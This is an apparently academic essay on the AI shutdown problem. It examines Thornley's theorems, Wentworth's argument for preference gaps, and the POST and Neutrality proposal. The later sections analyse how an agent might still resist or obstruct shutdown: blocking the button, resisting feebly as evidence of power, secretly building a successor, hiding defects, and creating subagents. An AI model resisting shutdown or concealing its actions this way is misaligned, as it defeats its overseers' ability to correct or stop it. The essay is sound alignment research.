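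An agent with an ordinary goal is unlikely to be exactly indifferent between shutting down and continuing. Suppose the fact-finder cares only about how many facts it finds in total, so it is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one only when their totals are equal. When the button might be pressed, the short trajectory contains the facts it has found so far, and the long one contains those plus whatever it would find next. As long as it expects to find more, it prefers the long one. Expected totals can also take any value, including fractions, so even an agent with more complicated preferences would be exactly indifferent only by coincidence or by design.

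### From the wanted behaviour to a gap

The Second Theorem starts with axioms and ends with preferences that nobody wanted. In *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, John Wentworth starts with the behaviour that people do want and asks what preferences an observer would infer from it. Let A1 and A2 be outcomes in which nobody presses the button, and B an outcome in which someone does. People want the agent to

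- spend resources to get A2 instead of A1, since otherwise it isn't useful
- refuse to spend resources on moving between A1 and B, in either direction
- refuse to spend resources on moving between A2 and B, in either direction.

If both refusals came from indifference, the agent would also be indifferent between A1 and A2. But it pays to get A2 instead of A1. At least one of the refusals must therefore reflect a preference gap, and an agent that maximizes expected utility has no preference gaps.

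Thornley replied that Wentworth's point was exactly right and that he had tried to say something similar with the Second Theorem. He also stated a rule that the inference needs: an agent will spend at least a small amount of resources to move probability from Y to X if and only if it prefers X to Y. The words "at least a small amount" matter because an observer can infer little from an agent's refusal to spend a large amount.

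In an invented example, an agent with complete preferences values A1 at 0, B at 0.5 and A2 at 1. Moving from A1 to A2 carries a penalty of 0.1, and changing the state of the button carries a penalty of 0.6. The agent accepts the move from A1 to A2 and refuses every offer to change the button. It behaves as people want, and an observer who ignored the penalties would wrongly infer a preference gap. This is the same safe range that the two-utility agent had when manipulation carried a high penalty.

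The agent's preference for or against B shows once there are more outcomes to compare. Suppose the outcomes without a press are worth 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. A fixed value for B can be within 0.6 of at most two of them, so in at least eight cases the agent will give up some value either to reach B or to avoid it. Wentworth accounts for this by requiring the offers to cover enough different pairs of outcomes.

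Sami Petersen raised another doubt in the comments on his post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, where Wentworth first made the argument. Choices are usually consistent with several different preferences. Someone who chooses A over B once may prefer A, be indifferent, or be unable to compare them, and under uncertainty the choice also depends on their beliefs. Wentworth accepted this but replied that any preferences an observer assigns to an agent with the desired behaviour will include a gap.

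However, the gap is in the observer's description of the agent's choices. Wentworth distinguishes these revealed preferences from any preferences that the agent's designers build into its decision procedure, and the two can differ. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the agent's revealed preferences must be incomplete, not that its designers must program incomplete preferences into it.

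### Does a solution need gaps?

Petersen's restatement in that exchange is a valid argument that makes usefulness depend on certain "other properties". To test its conclusion that a useful and shutdownable agent must have incomplete preferences, we need to know what those properties are. They must include Option Set Independence and Transitivity, which are required for the Second Theorem, and the First Theorem's conditions, which are required for the step from preference to manipulation. If a useful agent can lack any one of these properties, the restatement does not prove that preference gaps are necessary.

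Option Set Independence is the easiest to do without. In a utility-indifference agent, the correction term changes the value of shutdown whenever the agent's prospects change. Being shut down is worth more to the agent after the lottery win, so B can tie with A1 on one occasion and with A2 on another, and Wentworth's refusals don't conflict. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up anything to change the probability of a press, and that it works at its task as if nobody will press the button. Its other serious faults are a reason to reject this design, but they aren't evidence that every useful agent satisfies Option Set Independence.

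Giving up Transitivity instead of Completeness may only be a different way of describing the same choices. An agent might pick at random between S(5) and L(5), and between S(5) and L(5.1), but reliably pick L(5.1) over L(5). If we say that it weakly prefers neither option in the first two pairs, its preferences are incomplete. If we say that it weakly prefers each option to the other in those pairs, its preferences over these three trajectories are complete but violate Transitivity. Wentworth mentions in a footnote that one could relax transitivity, but says this leads into much wilder territory and does not pursue it.

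Petersen's post gives a reason to prefer the first description. He uses a condition called Suzumura consistency, which is weaker than transitivity and forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. Only the second description has such a cycle, in which the agent strictly prefers L(5.1) to L(5), weakly prefers L(5) to S(5), and weakly prefers S(5) to L(5.1). Preferences that are complete and Suzumura consistent must also be transitive, so someone who wants Suzumura consistency can't escape the theorem by keeping completeness and denying transitivity.

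These considerations favour giving up completeness, but they don't rule out giving up a different condition instead. Serious thinkers have defended other departures from the textbook conditions. Thorstad points out that Amartya Sen has challenged the requirement that preferences be independent of the option set, and that Larry Temkin has challenged transitivity. Those challenges concern what rationality requires, though, whereas an engineer wants to know which conditions a competent machine can do without.

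*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the stronger claim in its title. In its shutdown game, each act combines a task with an instruction to shut down or stay on. One of its conditions is that preferences over tasks and preferences over shutdown should not depend on each other. This condition alone does not require a gap. An agent that scores each task and adds 3 points for staying on has complete preferences and still meets the condition, because it ranks tasks in the same order whether or not it shuts down and always ranks staying on above shutdown for a given task. This agent will give up almost 3 points of task score to stay on. A gap requires the further condition that no improvement in the task can make up for a difference in shutdown.

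The pattern of choices itself still seems hard to avoid. Suppose people want an agent that gives up resources to do better work, never gives up even a trivial amount to change whether the button is pressed, and treats the same two outcomes alike whatever else is available. That agent must sometimes lack a preference between a pressed and an unpressed outcome even after one of them is improved. Under Thornley's behavioural test, this is a preference gap, whichever axiom one blames for it.

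The table lists the conditions used by each theorem and by Wentworth's argument. The First Theorem does not use completeness, so an agent with preference gaps can satisfy all of the theorem's conditions. An agent that does will still manipulate the button wherever it has a preference about whether the button is pressed.

| Result | Completeness | Transitivity | Option Set Independence | What else it needs |
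| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-utility result | Follows from expected utility | Follows from expected utility | Follows from a fixed utility function | A shutdown payoff that is too low or too high |
| First Theorem | Not used | Used | Used | Better Chances, Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, Backward Induction, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and a preference about the press |
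| Second Theorem | Used | Used | Used | Nothing for the proof; many same-length preferences for the dilemma |
| Shorter version of the Second Theorem | Used | Contained in the definition of indifference | Not a separate condition, since it defines preference by choices between two options | One preference between trajectories of the same length |
| Third Theorem | Used | Used | Used | Pareto Indifference and Patience |
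| Wentworth's converse argument | Fails, by the argument's conclusion | Used | Used tacitly | The wanted behaviour, and a rule linking preference to willingness to pay |

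## How a preference gap over trajectory length blocks the proofs

Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. The condition has two parts:

- the agent has a preference between many pairs of same-length trajectories
- the agent lacks a preference between every pair of different-length trajectories.

The first part allows the agent to be useful, and the second is meant to stop it from caring when it shuts down. POST puts almost no limits on what the agent prefers among trajectories of the same length. The agent might want more paperclips, or more money in its user's bank account. Thornley uses the paperclip-maker as the example when arguing that POST is safe, because the ability to shut down an agent matters most when it has the wrong goals.

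A POST-agent's preference gaps are like the one between pistachio and mint ice cream, but wider. Adding raisins to the mint could make someone prefer pistachio, but nothing makes a POST-agent prefer one trajectory to another of a different length. For example, a POST-agent that makes paperclips has no preference between ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and ⟨1, 1,000,000, shutdown⟩. Thornley sees no reason why a preference gap should have a maximum size.

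### Where each proof stops

The Second Theorem's proof relies on completeness, under which an agent with no preference between S(5) and L(5), the short and long trajectories with 5 kg of paperclips, must be indifferent between them. A POST-agent instead has a preference gap between them, so it can prefer L(5.1) to L(5) and still have no preference between L(5.1) and S(5). It can also satisfy the theorem's other conditions, Option Set Independence and Transitivity. The fact-finding agent with complete preferences had a preference about length in at least 30 of its 36 pairs, while a POST-agent that ranks facts just as finely has no such preference in any of them.

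A POST-agent neither prefers one of the two lives nor is indifferent between them, so none of the three cases in the Third Theorem's proof applies to it. POST also rules out both preferences in the theorem's conclusion, since each is between trajectories of different lengths. A POST-agent must therefore violate at least one of the theorem's conditions, but it only has to violate Completeness. It can satisfy Patience and Pareto Indifference because they concern only preferences between trajectories of the same length.

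A POST-agent can be patient without preferring longer trajectories. For example, it can prefer finding 101 facts at timestep 2 to finding 50 at timestep 1, as long as both trajectories have the same length. Thornley's original fact-finder would give up 50 facts to avoid shutdown only because it was indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩. Those trajectories differ in length, so a POST-agent has a preference gap between them.

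A POST-agent can satisfy all six conditions of the First Theorem, but the theorem applies only if the agent has a preference between the unpressed lottery U and the pressed lottery P. Every trajectory in U is longer than every trajectory in P, so a POST-agent has no preference between any trajectory in U and any trajectory in P. If it also has no preference between the lotteries themselves, which requires one more condition, the theorem does not apply to it.

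But under the First Theorem's conditions, the agent still sometimes chooses Prevent, which is worrying. Better Chances holds in both directions, so an agent that doesn't prefer U to P doesn't prefer a higher chance of U either. The agent therefore has no preference between Prevent, Leave and Cause, and under Thornley's behavioural definition, this means it chooses between them at random.

### Random resistance

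Thornley considers a more general form of this worry. A POST-agent will sometimes resist shutdown if resisting and allowing it lead to trajectories of different lengths. For example, it would choose at random between ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ if each were certain.

He replies that a capable agent in the real world never faces such a choice. Resisting or allowing shutdown may greatly change the probability of an early shutdown, but every trajectory length remains possible either way. The options are therefore same-length lotteries, and POST does not forbid preferences between those.

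His argument is that competence requires the agent never to rule out a length under one action while thinking it possible under another. Suppose the agent gives length *l* probability 0 if it takes action b, and then takes b. If it updates by conditioning on its evidence E, its new probability for *l* is

Pr(*l* | E) = Pr(*l* and E) / Pr(E) = 0,

because the probability of *l* and E together can't exceed the probability of *l*. No evidence could ever change the agent's mind. Thornley imagines God telling it that its trajectory will have length *l*, then offering a bet in which it loses the farm if *l* happens and gains nothing otherwise. The agent might accept.

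This is a good reason for an ideal reasoner to avoid probabilities of 0, but it is less reassuring about a trained system that ignores remote possibilities, as people often do. In the earlier example, Resist leads to length 1 or length 2. If Allow leads to ⟨1, shutdown⟩ for certain, the two lotteries share only one length, and Thornley's conditions imply that the agent has no preference between them, so it sometimes resists. If Allow has even a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩, the lotteries have the same lengths, and the rest of his argument implies that the agent always allows shutdown. For the design to work, the agent has to treat these two cases very differently, even though its beliefs barely differ between them.

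Even if every real choice is between same-length lotteries, POST does not say which one the agent will prefer. That takes several more steps.

### From trajectories to lotteries

Thornley first extends POST to *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries*, or POSL. Engineers could train for POSL directly, but he also derives it from POST and three other conditions.

Under *Negative Dominance*, an agent that prefers lottery X to lottery Y must prefer some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y. If the two lotteries have no trajectory length in common, POST rules out any such preference, so the agent has no preference between the lotteries. This is the extra condition needed to keep the First Theorem from applying, since U and P have no length in common.

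Lotteries that share some of their lengths are a harder case. Suppose an agent that makes money for its user will face one of three equally likely circumstances. Option A earns $3 in a life of length 1 in all three. Option B earns $2 in a life of length 1 in the first two, and $5 in a life of length 2 in the third. The agent prefers A's result in the first two circumstances and has no preference in the third, so we might expect it to prefer A.

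Thornley shows that this leads to trouble. In the table, "$5, 2" means that the agent earns $5 in a life of length 2.

| Option | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $3, 1 | $3, 1 | $3, 1 |
| B | $2, 1 | $2, 1 | $5, 2 |
| C | $1, 1 | $4, 2 | $4, 2 |
| D | $3, 2 | $3, 2 | $3, 2 |
| E | $5, 1 | $2, 2 | $2, 2 |
| F | $4, 1 | $4, 1 | $1, 2 |

Each option is better than the one below it in two circumstances and not comparable with it in the third, and F is better than A in the same way. An agent that followed the apparent advantage would prefer A to B, B to C, and so on to F, and then F to A. At every step, the money falls by $1 in two circumstances while the length changes in the third. Because the agent has no preferences across lengths, the money in the third circumstance can rise without reducing the earlier option's apparent advantage. With 100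 equally likely circumstances, the same construction gives a cycle in which each option is better than the next in 99 of them.

*Acyclicity* forbids such cycles of preference. *Non-Arbitrariness* says, roughly, that if an agent has any preference between lotteries that share only some lengths, then for some positive ε, it prefers one such lottery to another whenever the first is better with probability at least 1 − ε and never worse. Under this condition, any agent with a preference between such lotteries would have a cycle of preferences, so an agent that satisfies both conditions has no such preferences.

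Non-Arbitrariness is the easiest of the three conditions to doubt. An agent could have one preference between two such lotteries and no others, which would be odd but would not create a cycle. The argument that POST-agents allow shutdown does not depend on Non-Arbitrariness, because it uses only the first half of POSL, about lotteries with no length in common. That half needs only POST and Negative Dominance. The other half helps support Neutrality+, a stronger condition that Thornley uses to argue that POST-agents can be useful.

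### Paying to shift probability

The next condition is *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*, or ILPACS. Thornley introduces it with the example of an ice-cream shop that spins a wheel to choose your free flavour. You have no preference between any of the flavours on the wheel. For a dollar, the seller will bias the wheel towards one of them, though he can't rule out the rest. Thornley says that you will keep your dollar, whether your lack of preference is indifference or a preference gap.

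To state the condition exactly, write two lotteries as mixtures, with every probability strictly between 0 and 1:

X = p₁X₁ + p₂X₂ + … + pₙXₙ

Y = q₁Y₁ + q₂Y₂ + … + qₙYₙ

Suppose the agent has no preference between any two of the lotteries X₁ to Xₙ, weakly prefers each of them to its counterpart in Y, and strictly prefers at least one of them to its counterpart. Then ILPACS implies that the agent prefers X to Y, however much the probabilities differ.

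An agent that maximizes expected utility and is indifferent among X₁, …, Xₙ won't give anything up to shift probability between them, because they all have the same utility and the shift gains it nothing. The reasoning is less straightforward for preference gaps. By definition, a gap between two options survives some improvement or worsening of one of them, so it isn't obvious why losing one dollar, or one paperclip, should always determine the agent's choice.

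Thornley gives two further arguments. In the first, the shop lets you choose a flavour directly on Mondays but makes you use the wheel on Tuesdays. He finds it strange for someone to be willing to spin the wheel on Monday and then pay to bias it on Tuesday. In the second, a barista is equally likely to hand a coffee-fetching agent either of two identical cups, and the agent spends its user's money on a bribe to make one more likely. This gains the user nothing, so ordinary training would discourage the bribe. Thornley expects this to generalize, because if training has left an agent choosing at random between two options, the user probably doesn't mind which one the agent gets.

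The ice-cream agent with two scores per flavour shows how one could resist ILPACS. It gives pistachio 3 for richness and 1 for freshness, gives mint the reverse, and prefers one option to another only if the first scores higher on both. To extend the example, suppose the wheel lands on pistachio with probability 0.9 and on mint with probability 0.1. A bribe swaps these probabilities but makes each flavour blander, lowering both its scores by 0.1.

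| Choice | Expected richness | Expected freshness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bribe | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Bribe | 1.1 | 2.7 |

If the agent compares expected scores, it has no preference here and sometimes pays the bribe. That violates ILPACS, but the agent doesn't seem incompetent, because it gives up some richness for some freshness and can't rank trades of that kind.

A similar agent could satisfy POST, POSL and all three conditions used to derive POSL, and still resist shutdown. This agent compares two lotteries only if they give every trajectory length exactly the same probability, and then prefers the one with more expected paperclips. Allow and Resist in Thornley's example give the lengths different probabilities, so the agent has no preference between them and sometimes resists.

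This second agent would be incompetent, because nearly everything it did would slightly change its expected shutdown time, and so it would choose nearly all its actions at random. Training for competence would probably eliminate it, which supports Thornley's expectation that competent agents will satisfy ILPACS. But the example shows that a preference gap over length keeps an agent from resisting shutdown only if the agent also handles uncertainty in a particular way. There are other sensible ways to handle a preference gap, so training for ILPACS would be safer than waiting for it to appear.

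### Neutrality

From POSL and ILPACS, Thornley proves *Neutrality*, the condition that the agent never pays a cost to shift probability between trajectory lengths. More exactly, the agent always chooses lottery X over lottery Y if

- X and Y are same-length lotteries
- the agent weakly prefers X to Y conditional on each length that they make possible
- the agent strictly prefers X to Y conditional on at least one of those lengths.

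To prove this, he divides each lottery by trajectory length. Let X₁ be what X gives if the trajectory has the shortest possible length, X₂ what it gives at the next shortest, and so on, and let Y₁, Y₂ and so on be the matching parts of Y. No two parts of X share a length, so by POSL the agent has no preference between any two of them. By the second and third conditions, each part of X is at least as preferred as the matching part of Y, and one is strictly preferred. By ILPACS, the agent therefore prefers X to Y.

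Thornley reports that Petersen has another derivation, in unpublished work, that replaces ILPACS with a different principle. This principle groups trajectories into classes whose members the agent can compare with each other. It requires the agent to prefer one lottery to another if the first is at least as good in every class and better in one. If a POST-agent can compare all trajectories of the same length, each class contains all the trajectories of one length. The new principle then comes close to assuming Neutrality, so it probably won't persuade someone who doubts ILPACS.

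Neutrality does not settle the choice between two lotteries when each is better than the other at some trajectory length, as when an investment pays off only if the agent runs for long enough. Neutrality+ covers those cases.

### Allow and Resist

In the paperclip-maker's choice from earlier, Resist has the higher expected total, with 1.8 paperclips to Allow's 1.2. But Allow gives one paperclip rather than none in a life of length 1, and three rather than two in a life of length 2. Since these are same-length lotteries and the agent prefers Allow at both lengths, Neutrality implies that it always allows shutdown.

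Resisting reduces the total by one paperclip whichever length the life has, and it raises the probability of the long life from 0.1 to 0.9. With either action, the long life contains two more paperclips than the short one, so the higher probability adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the expected total. An agent that maximizes the expected total resists, because the net change is −1 + 1.6 = +0.6. A neutral agent counts only the lost paperclip, because it doesn't prefer the long life to the short one.

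In a variation on Thornley's example, the agent can lose less by resisting shutdown. A loss of 0.01 could mean a 1% chance of losing one paperclip at the first timestep, however long the agent lives.

| Cost of resisting | Expected total from Resist | Maximizer of the expected total | Neutral agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.80 | Resists | Allows |
| 0.01 | 2.79 | Resists | Allows |
| 0 | 2.80 | Resists | No verdict from Neutrality |

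The neutral agent allows shutdown if it would lose anything by resisting, however little. If it would lose nothing, neither action is better at either length, and Neutrality does not settle the choice. Better Chances then implies that the agent has no preference and so chooses at random. This happens in the First Theorem's shutdown-influencing state, where the agent loses nothing by tampering with the button. Thornley's reply about same-length lotteries therefore removes the worry about random resistance only if the agent also loses something by resisting.

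The same reasoning covers attempts to cause shutdown. A neutral agent won't give up paperclips to shift probability between lengths, so it won't waste one to make the short life more likely. Thornley states a matching condition about what an agent gives up when it seeks shutdown.

### More than two options

Neutrality concerns choices between two lotteries, but an agent usually has many ways to resist or allow shutdown. Thornley adds *Maximality*, which says that the agent never chooses a lottery if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among those that remain. This extends his behavioural definition of preference to larger sets of options. Without it, an agent might always choose Allow over Resist when those were its only options, but sometimes choose Resist when it had a third.

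The last condition, *Resisting Shutdown is Costly* or ReSIC, describes the situation as the agent sees it. For every available way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that

- makes the same lengths possible
- is weakly preferred at each of those lengths
- is strictly preferred at one or more of them.

Each way of resisting shutdown can be worse than a different alternative. For example, hacking the button might be worse than using the same computing power to make paperclips, and threatening the operator might be worse than using the same time to order wire.

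In any situation where ReSIC is true, Neutrality implies that the agent prefers some way of allowing shutdown to each way of resisting it. Maximality then implies that the agent never chooses to resist. If the agent has finitely many options and its preferences contain no cycles, at least one option remains, and it must be a way of allowing shutdown.

Thornley thinks that ReSIC is true in almost all situations, because resisting uses some time, energy or computing power that the agent can rarely also use for its goal. But the alternative to resisting must be no worse at any trajectory length, so it isn't enough for resisting to be worse overall. ReSIC can fail if the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the button, or if surviving after resistance would show that the agent is powerful. It can also fail if the agent values resisting for its own sake, which Thornley thinks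 is the only kind of same-length preference that engineers have to avoid in practice.

### The windshield objection

The agent allows shutdown because Allow is better however long its life turns out to be. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning, and it can go badly wrong when the agent's choice affects which outcome happens. Thornley takes an example from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character asks for $10 to protect your car while you are away. Whether you return to find the windshield intact or smashed, you will wish you had kept the $10. But you should pay, because paying makes him much less likely to smash the windshield.

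Thorstad illustrates the same objection with a tax-dodger. Whether or not the tax-dodger goes to jail, he would rather not have paid his taxes, so he concludes that he shouldn't pay. He forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad argues that a neutral agent reasons similarly, because it does as well as it can at each trajectory length and ignores its chance to make the trajectory longer.

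Thornley replies that the windshield argument fails because it relies on a preference that the POST-agent lacks. You prefer paying and having an intact windshield to not paying and having a smashed one, so it is worth $10 to you to make the first outcome more likely. For the same reasoning to apply to the agent, it would have to prefer ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ to ⟨1, shutdown⟩, and POST rules out that preference because the trajectories differ in length.

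This is a convincing defence of the agent's reasoning. The tax-dodger gets an outcome that he regards as worse, whereas the POST-agent doesn't regard a short life as worse than a long one. The agent still knows that resisting would make a long life more likely. Someone might still say that it should treat this shift in probability as something it can't compare with a paperclip, instead of ignoring it, but that is an objection to ILPACS, not to how the agent reasons about probabilities.

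Thorstad's objection is also about what the agent's users lose, and Thornley's reply does not address that. Thorstad describes a small grid in which an agent collects coins for two timesteps, or for five if it first presses a button. An agent trained in the ordinary way often learns to press the button and collect more coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between the shorter and the longer game, however many coins the longer game offers. He concludes that the loss in performance has no upper limit. For a user who wants coins, the agent's lack of preference for the longer game is a defect, even if the agent has made no mistake by its own standards. Whether the defect is worth accepting depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist when someone needs to shut it down.

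### What is proved and what is expected

Thornley separates the conditions that engineers would train into an agent from those he expects a competent agent to satisfy anyway. The table also separates the theorems from the claims they rely on.

| Step | Status |
| --- | --- |
| POST | To be trained |
| No length has probability 0 under one action and a positive probability under another | Expected of competent agents |
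| Negative Dominance, Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness | Expected of competent agents |
| POST and those three conditions imply POSL | Proved, and engineers could also train for POSL directly |
| ILPACS | Expected of competent agents, with encouragement from ordinary training |
| POSL and ILPACS imply Neutrality | Proved |
| Maximality | Assumed, as an extension of the definition of preference |
| ReSIC | A claim about situations, which Thornley argues is almost always true |
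| Neutrality, Maximality and ReSIC imply no resistance | Proved |

The proofs are short and easy to check, so the disagreement is about the other rows. ILPACS and the claim about zero probabilities need the most support, because an agent that violates either can satisfy POST and still sometimes resist. Thornley argues that competent agents would satisfy both. This argument is strongest for very capable agents, which are also best able to resist. A less capable agent might ignore a remote possibility or sometimes give something up for a pointless shift in probability, and so sometimes resist even if its training for POST had succeeded.

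## Cases in which a neutral agent may still interfere with shutdown

The proof that a neutral agent never resists shutdown applies only where ReSIC is true, meaning that resisting leaves the agent worse off at some trajectory length and better off at none. The table compares the earlier choice between Allow and Resist with three cases where this condition fails.

Each pair of figures gives the agent's expected number of paperclips at lengths 1 and 2. The last column applies Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up the utility it expects at each length and ignores how likely each length is. The factory's figures are invented. The sums count each paperclip as one unit of utility at either length, and they are not in Thornley's paper.

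| Case | Allow | Resist | Neutrality | Sum across lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 1 and 3 | 0 and 2 | Allows | 4 against 2, allows |
| Factory on top of the button | 1 and 3 | 1.1 and 3.3 | Resists | 4 against 4.4, resists |
| Survival as evidence of power | 1 and 3 | 0 and 10 | No verdict | 4 against 10, resists |
| Resistance that costs nothing | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | No verdict | 4 against 4, no verdict |

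### Accidental obstruction

Thornley imagines a neutral agent that cares only about paperclips and builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only button that shuts the agent down. The agent already uses all its resources to make paperclips, so it has none left to put to better use. If building there counts as resisting shutdown, ReSIC is false. Given the figures in the table, Neutrality even requires the agent to build on the button, because that site is better at both lengths.

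Thornley replies that the agent has no interest in the button and would leave it alone if it were somewhere else. This may technically meet the requirement of the shutdown problem, which forbids only *trying* to prevent a press, but people still can't shut the agent down. He proposes giving them several ways to do it, so that the agent is extremely unlikely to block them all by chance.

The remedy assumes that the mechanisms fail independently. If the agent has a 10% chance of blocking each of five independent mechanisms, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of blocking all five. But if there is a 1% chance that it does something that blocks all of them, adding more mechanisms can't bring the risk below 1%. This could happen if the mechanisms share a power supply or a network, or if the agent keeps building factories until it has covered every button.

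All five shutdown mechanisms also depend on someone deciding to use them. A commenter on one of Thornley's forum posts argued that avoiding shutdown is a natural side effect of tricking people, manipulating them or hiding things from them, and that these actions will often help an agent get what it prefers among trajectories of the same length. The commenter doubted that "incidental" was a good word for this. Suppose an agent hides a product's defects because this brings in more money however long it runs. Its user sees nothing wrong and so doesn't use any of the mechanisms. Adding more buttons wouldn't help. Engineers would have to change the agent's preferences among trajectories of the same length, but the design was supposed to let them shut the agent down even if they got those preferences wrong at first.

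A neutral agent can also obstruct shutdown through other agents it creates. An agent that makes paperclips might create new agents just to get more work done, and these might resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easy way for an agent to make a new one is to copy itself, and a perfect copy will also be neutral. To make a capable agent that isn't neutral, it would probably need to set up a training process. It would then face an alignment problem of its own, and people could watch for the training process.

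In a forum comment, Thornley concedes that POST alone doesn't prevent an agent from creating subagents, since the agent will do so if that looks good enough at every trajectory length. His argument about copying also assumes that the agent has to make its own helpers, but it might be able to hire or download a capable agent that isn't neutral.

### Survival as evidence of power

In Thornley's *Evidence of Power* case, Allow is the same as before, with a 0.1 chance of the longer life. Resisting leads to ⟨0, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.1 and ⟨0, 10, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.9. The agent expects 10 paperclips at timestep 2 because it would take surviving after resisting as a sign that it is powerful. Thornley credits Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt for suggesting such cases.

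Allow is better than Resist at length 1, where it yields one paperclip and Resist yields none, but worse at length 2, where it yields three and Resist yields ten. Neutrality therefore doesn't determine which option the agent chooses, and Thornley says that a neutral agent may resist. Under Neutrality+, the agent always resists, because the paperclips summed across both lengths come to 4 for Allow and 10 for Resist.

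An invented example shows where the extra paperclips come from. Suppose the agent is either strong or weak. If it is still running at timestep 2, it will make 10 paperclips then if strong and 2 if weak. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip at timestep 1 and has the same small chance of surviving whether strong or weak. If it resists, it makes no paperclip at timestep 1 and survives with probability 0.9 if strong and 0.1 if weak.

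| What the agent believes | Allow | Resist | Choice under Neutrality+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is strong | 1 + 11 = 12 | 0 + 10 = 10 | Allows |
| It is weak | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 | Allows |
| Each is equally likely | 1 + 7 = 8 | 0 + 9.2 = 9.2 | Resists |

The agent would allow shutdown if it knew it was strong or knew it was weak, but it resists when it doesn't know. Resisting changes which version of the agent survives, because a weak agent that resists usually has a short life, but it doesn't make the agent any stronger. If the agent resists and survives, it is 90% likely to be strong, so it expects more paperclips in the long life. It ignores the fact that a weak agent is more likely to have a short life.

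Thornley notes that this effect can arise even under causal decision theory, which judges actions only by what they cause, because the agent conditions on the length of its life and not on its own choice.

Engineers could change whether the agent resists in Evidence of Power by changing how much weight it gives the long life. If a paperclip in the long life is worth *w* times as much as one in the short life, the agent resists when 10*w* > 1 + 3*w*, that is, when *w* > 1/7. An agent with *w* = 1/7 behaves as if it had a fixed 1 in 8 chance of the long life. But Thornley wants useful agents to behave as if early shutdown were unlikely, since otherwise they would neglect long-term investments. That requires a much larger *w*, which makes the agent more likely to resist in cases like this.

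### Why the agent might resist feebly

Thornley argues that if surviving after resistance is evidence of power, surviving after very little resistance is almost certainly stronger evidence. He therefore adds an option to resist with few resources, which leads to ⟨0, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8999 and ⟨0, 11, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.1001. Compared with resisting with many resources, this option gives the same result at length 1 and one more paperclip at length 2. Neutrality and Maximality therefore imply that the agent never resists with many resources when it can resist with few. It still resists, because the sum across the two lengths is 11, compared with 4 for Allow, but its chance of surviving rises only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

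In Thornley's example, a feeble attempt to resist shutdown raises the average number of paperclips at timestep 2, among cases where the agent survives, from 2 to 11. This requires the attempt to change which agents survive. If the original 10% of cases still survived with 2 paperclips each, the extra 0.01% would have to average about 9,000 to raise the overall average to 11. Thornley's figures make more sense if people would have left a weak agent running had it cooperated, but shut it down because it resisted. If people ignore a feeble attempt, the agent learns almost nothing from surviving it and has no reason to make one.

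In the example with strong and weak agents, suppose a feeble attempt succeeds 19% of the time for a strong agent and 1% of the time for a weak one. A survivor is then 95% likely to be strong and expects 9.6 paperclips. The agent prefers the feeble attempt to the vigorous one, although its overall chance of surviving is 10% instead of 50%. This preference supports Thornley's conclusion. But the agent also has a 10% chance of surviving if it allows shutdown, and a survivor is then only 50% likely to be strong. The feeble attempt therefore raises the chance that a strong agent keeps running from 5% to 9.5%. A low success rate is less reassuring if the agents that succeed are the ones people most need to stop.

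Thornley also expects resistance to be overt, because hiding it takes resources and a neutral agent won't use any just to delay shutdown. The commenter who raised the worry about side effects gave a counterexample. A paperclip-maker secretly builds a successor that will make paperclips at all costs. If people find out, they may shut down the original agent, which doesn't matter to it, but they will also fight the successor, which would reduce the number of paperclips. If nobody shuts the agent down before it finishes, it therefore makes more paperclips by keeping the project secret. Secrecy is better at that length, so building the successor openly is no longer at least as good at every length.

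The commenter offered this as a worst case, not a forecast. The case shows that a neutral agent can have a reason to hide things even though it doesn't care when it shuts down. Thornley replied that surviving after acting openly would be good news too, because it would suggest people were more willing to cooperate than the agent had thought.

### Resistance that costs nothing

If resisting shutdown makes the agent neither better nor worse off at any trajectory length, Neutrality+ doesn't determine the choice either, so the agent still chooses at random. Thornley expects this to be rare because resisting uses up resources, but using a resource makes the agent worse off only if the agent has another use for it. For example, an agent waiting for a reply may lose nothing by using computing time it can't save to tamper with the shutdown button.

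Ties can also arise in ordinary work. An agent writing a progress report might have two equally good wordings, one of which makes its operator less worried. It will sometimes choose that wording and sometimes the other, so its choices won't consistently favour survival. Random choice is more dangerous when one of the options is irreversible. An agent that gets ten opportunities to permanently disable its shutdown button without giving anything up, and takes each with probability 1/2, has only about a 0.1% chance of leaving the button working.

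### Thornley's other replies

Thornley makes the same point about cooperation in reply to Evidence of Power. An agent that allows shutdown and survives learns that people may let it pursue its goals. He expects this evidence to outweigh the evidence of power, because he expects agents to be more uncertain about people than about themselves. In his example, the sum favours Allow only if the number of paperclips the agent expects at timestep 2, after allowing shutdown and surviving, rises from 2 to more than 8.

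That might happen if the agent's survival meant that people had inspected its work and changed their minds. But the agent might also have survived because the button failed, which would be little evidence of what people wanted. The commenter thought it extremely unclear which would be the main explanation in such unlikely situations, and the formal conditions don't settle this.

His next reply is that such evidence matters less as the agent becomes surer of its own power and of how people will respond, while the resources used in resistance always count against resisting. The example with strong and weak agents supports this, since the agent allows shutdown once it knows whether it is strong or weak. But the fewer resources resistance uses, the surer the agent must be before it allows shutdown. If resisting uses one paperclip, the agent resists when it thinks the probability that it is strong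 is between about 4% and 71%. If resisting uses a hundredth of a paperclip, the range widens to between about 0.03% and 99.7%.

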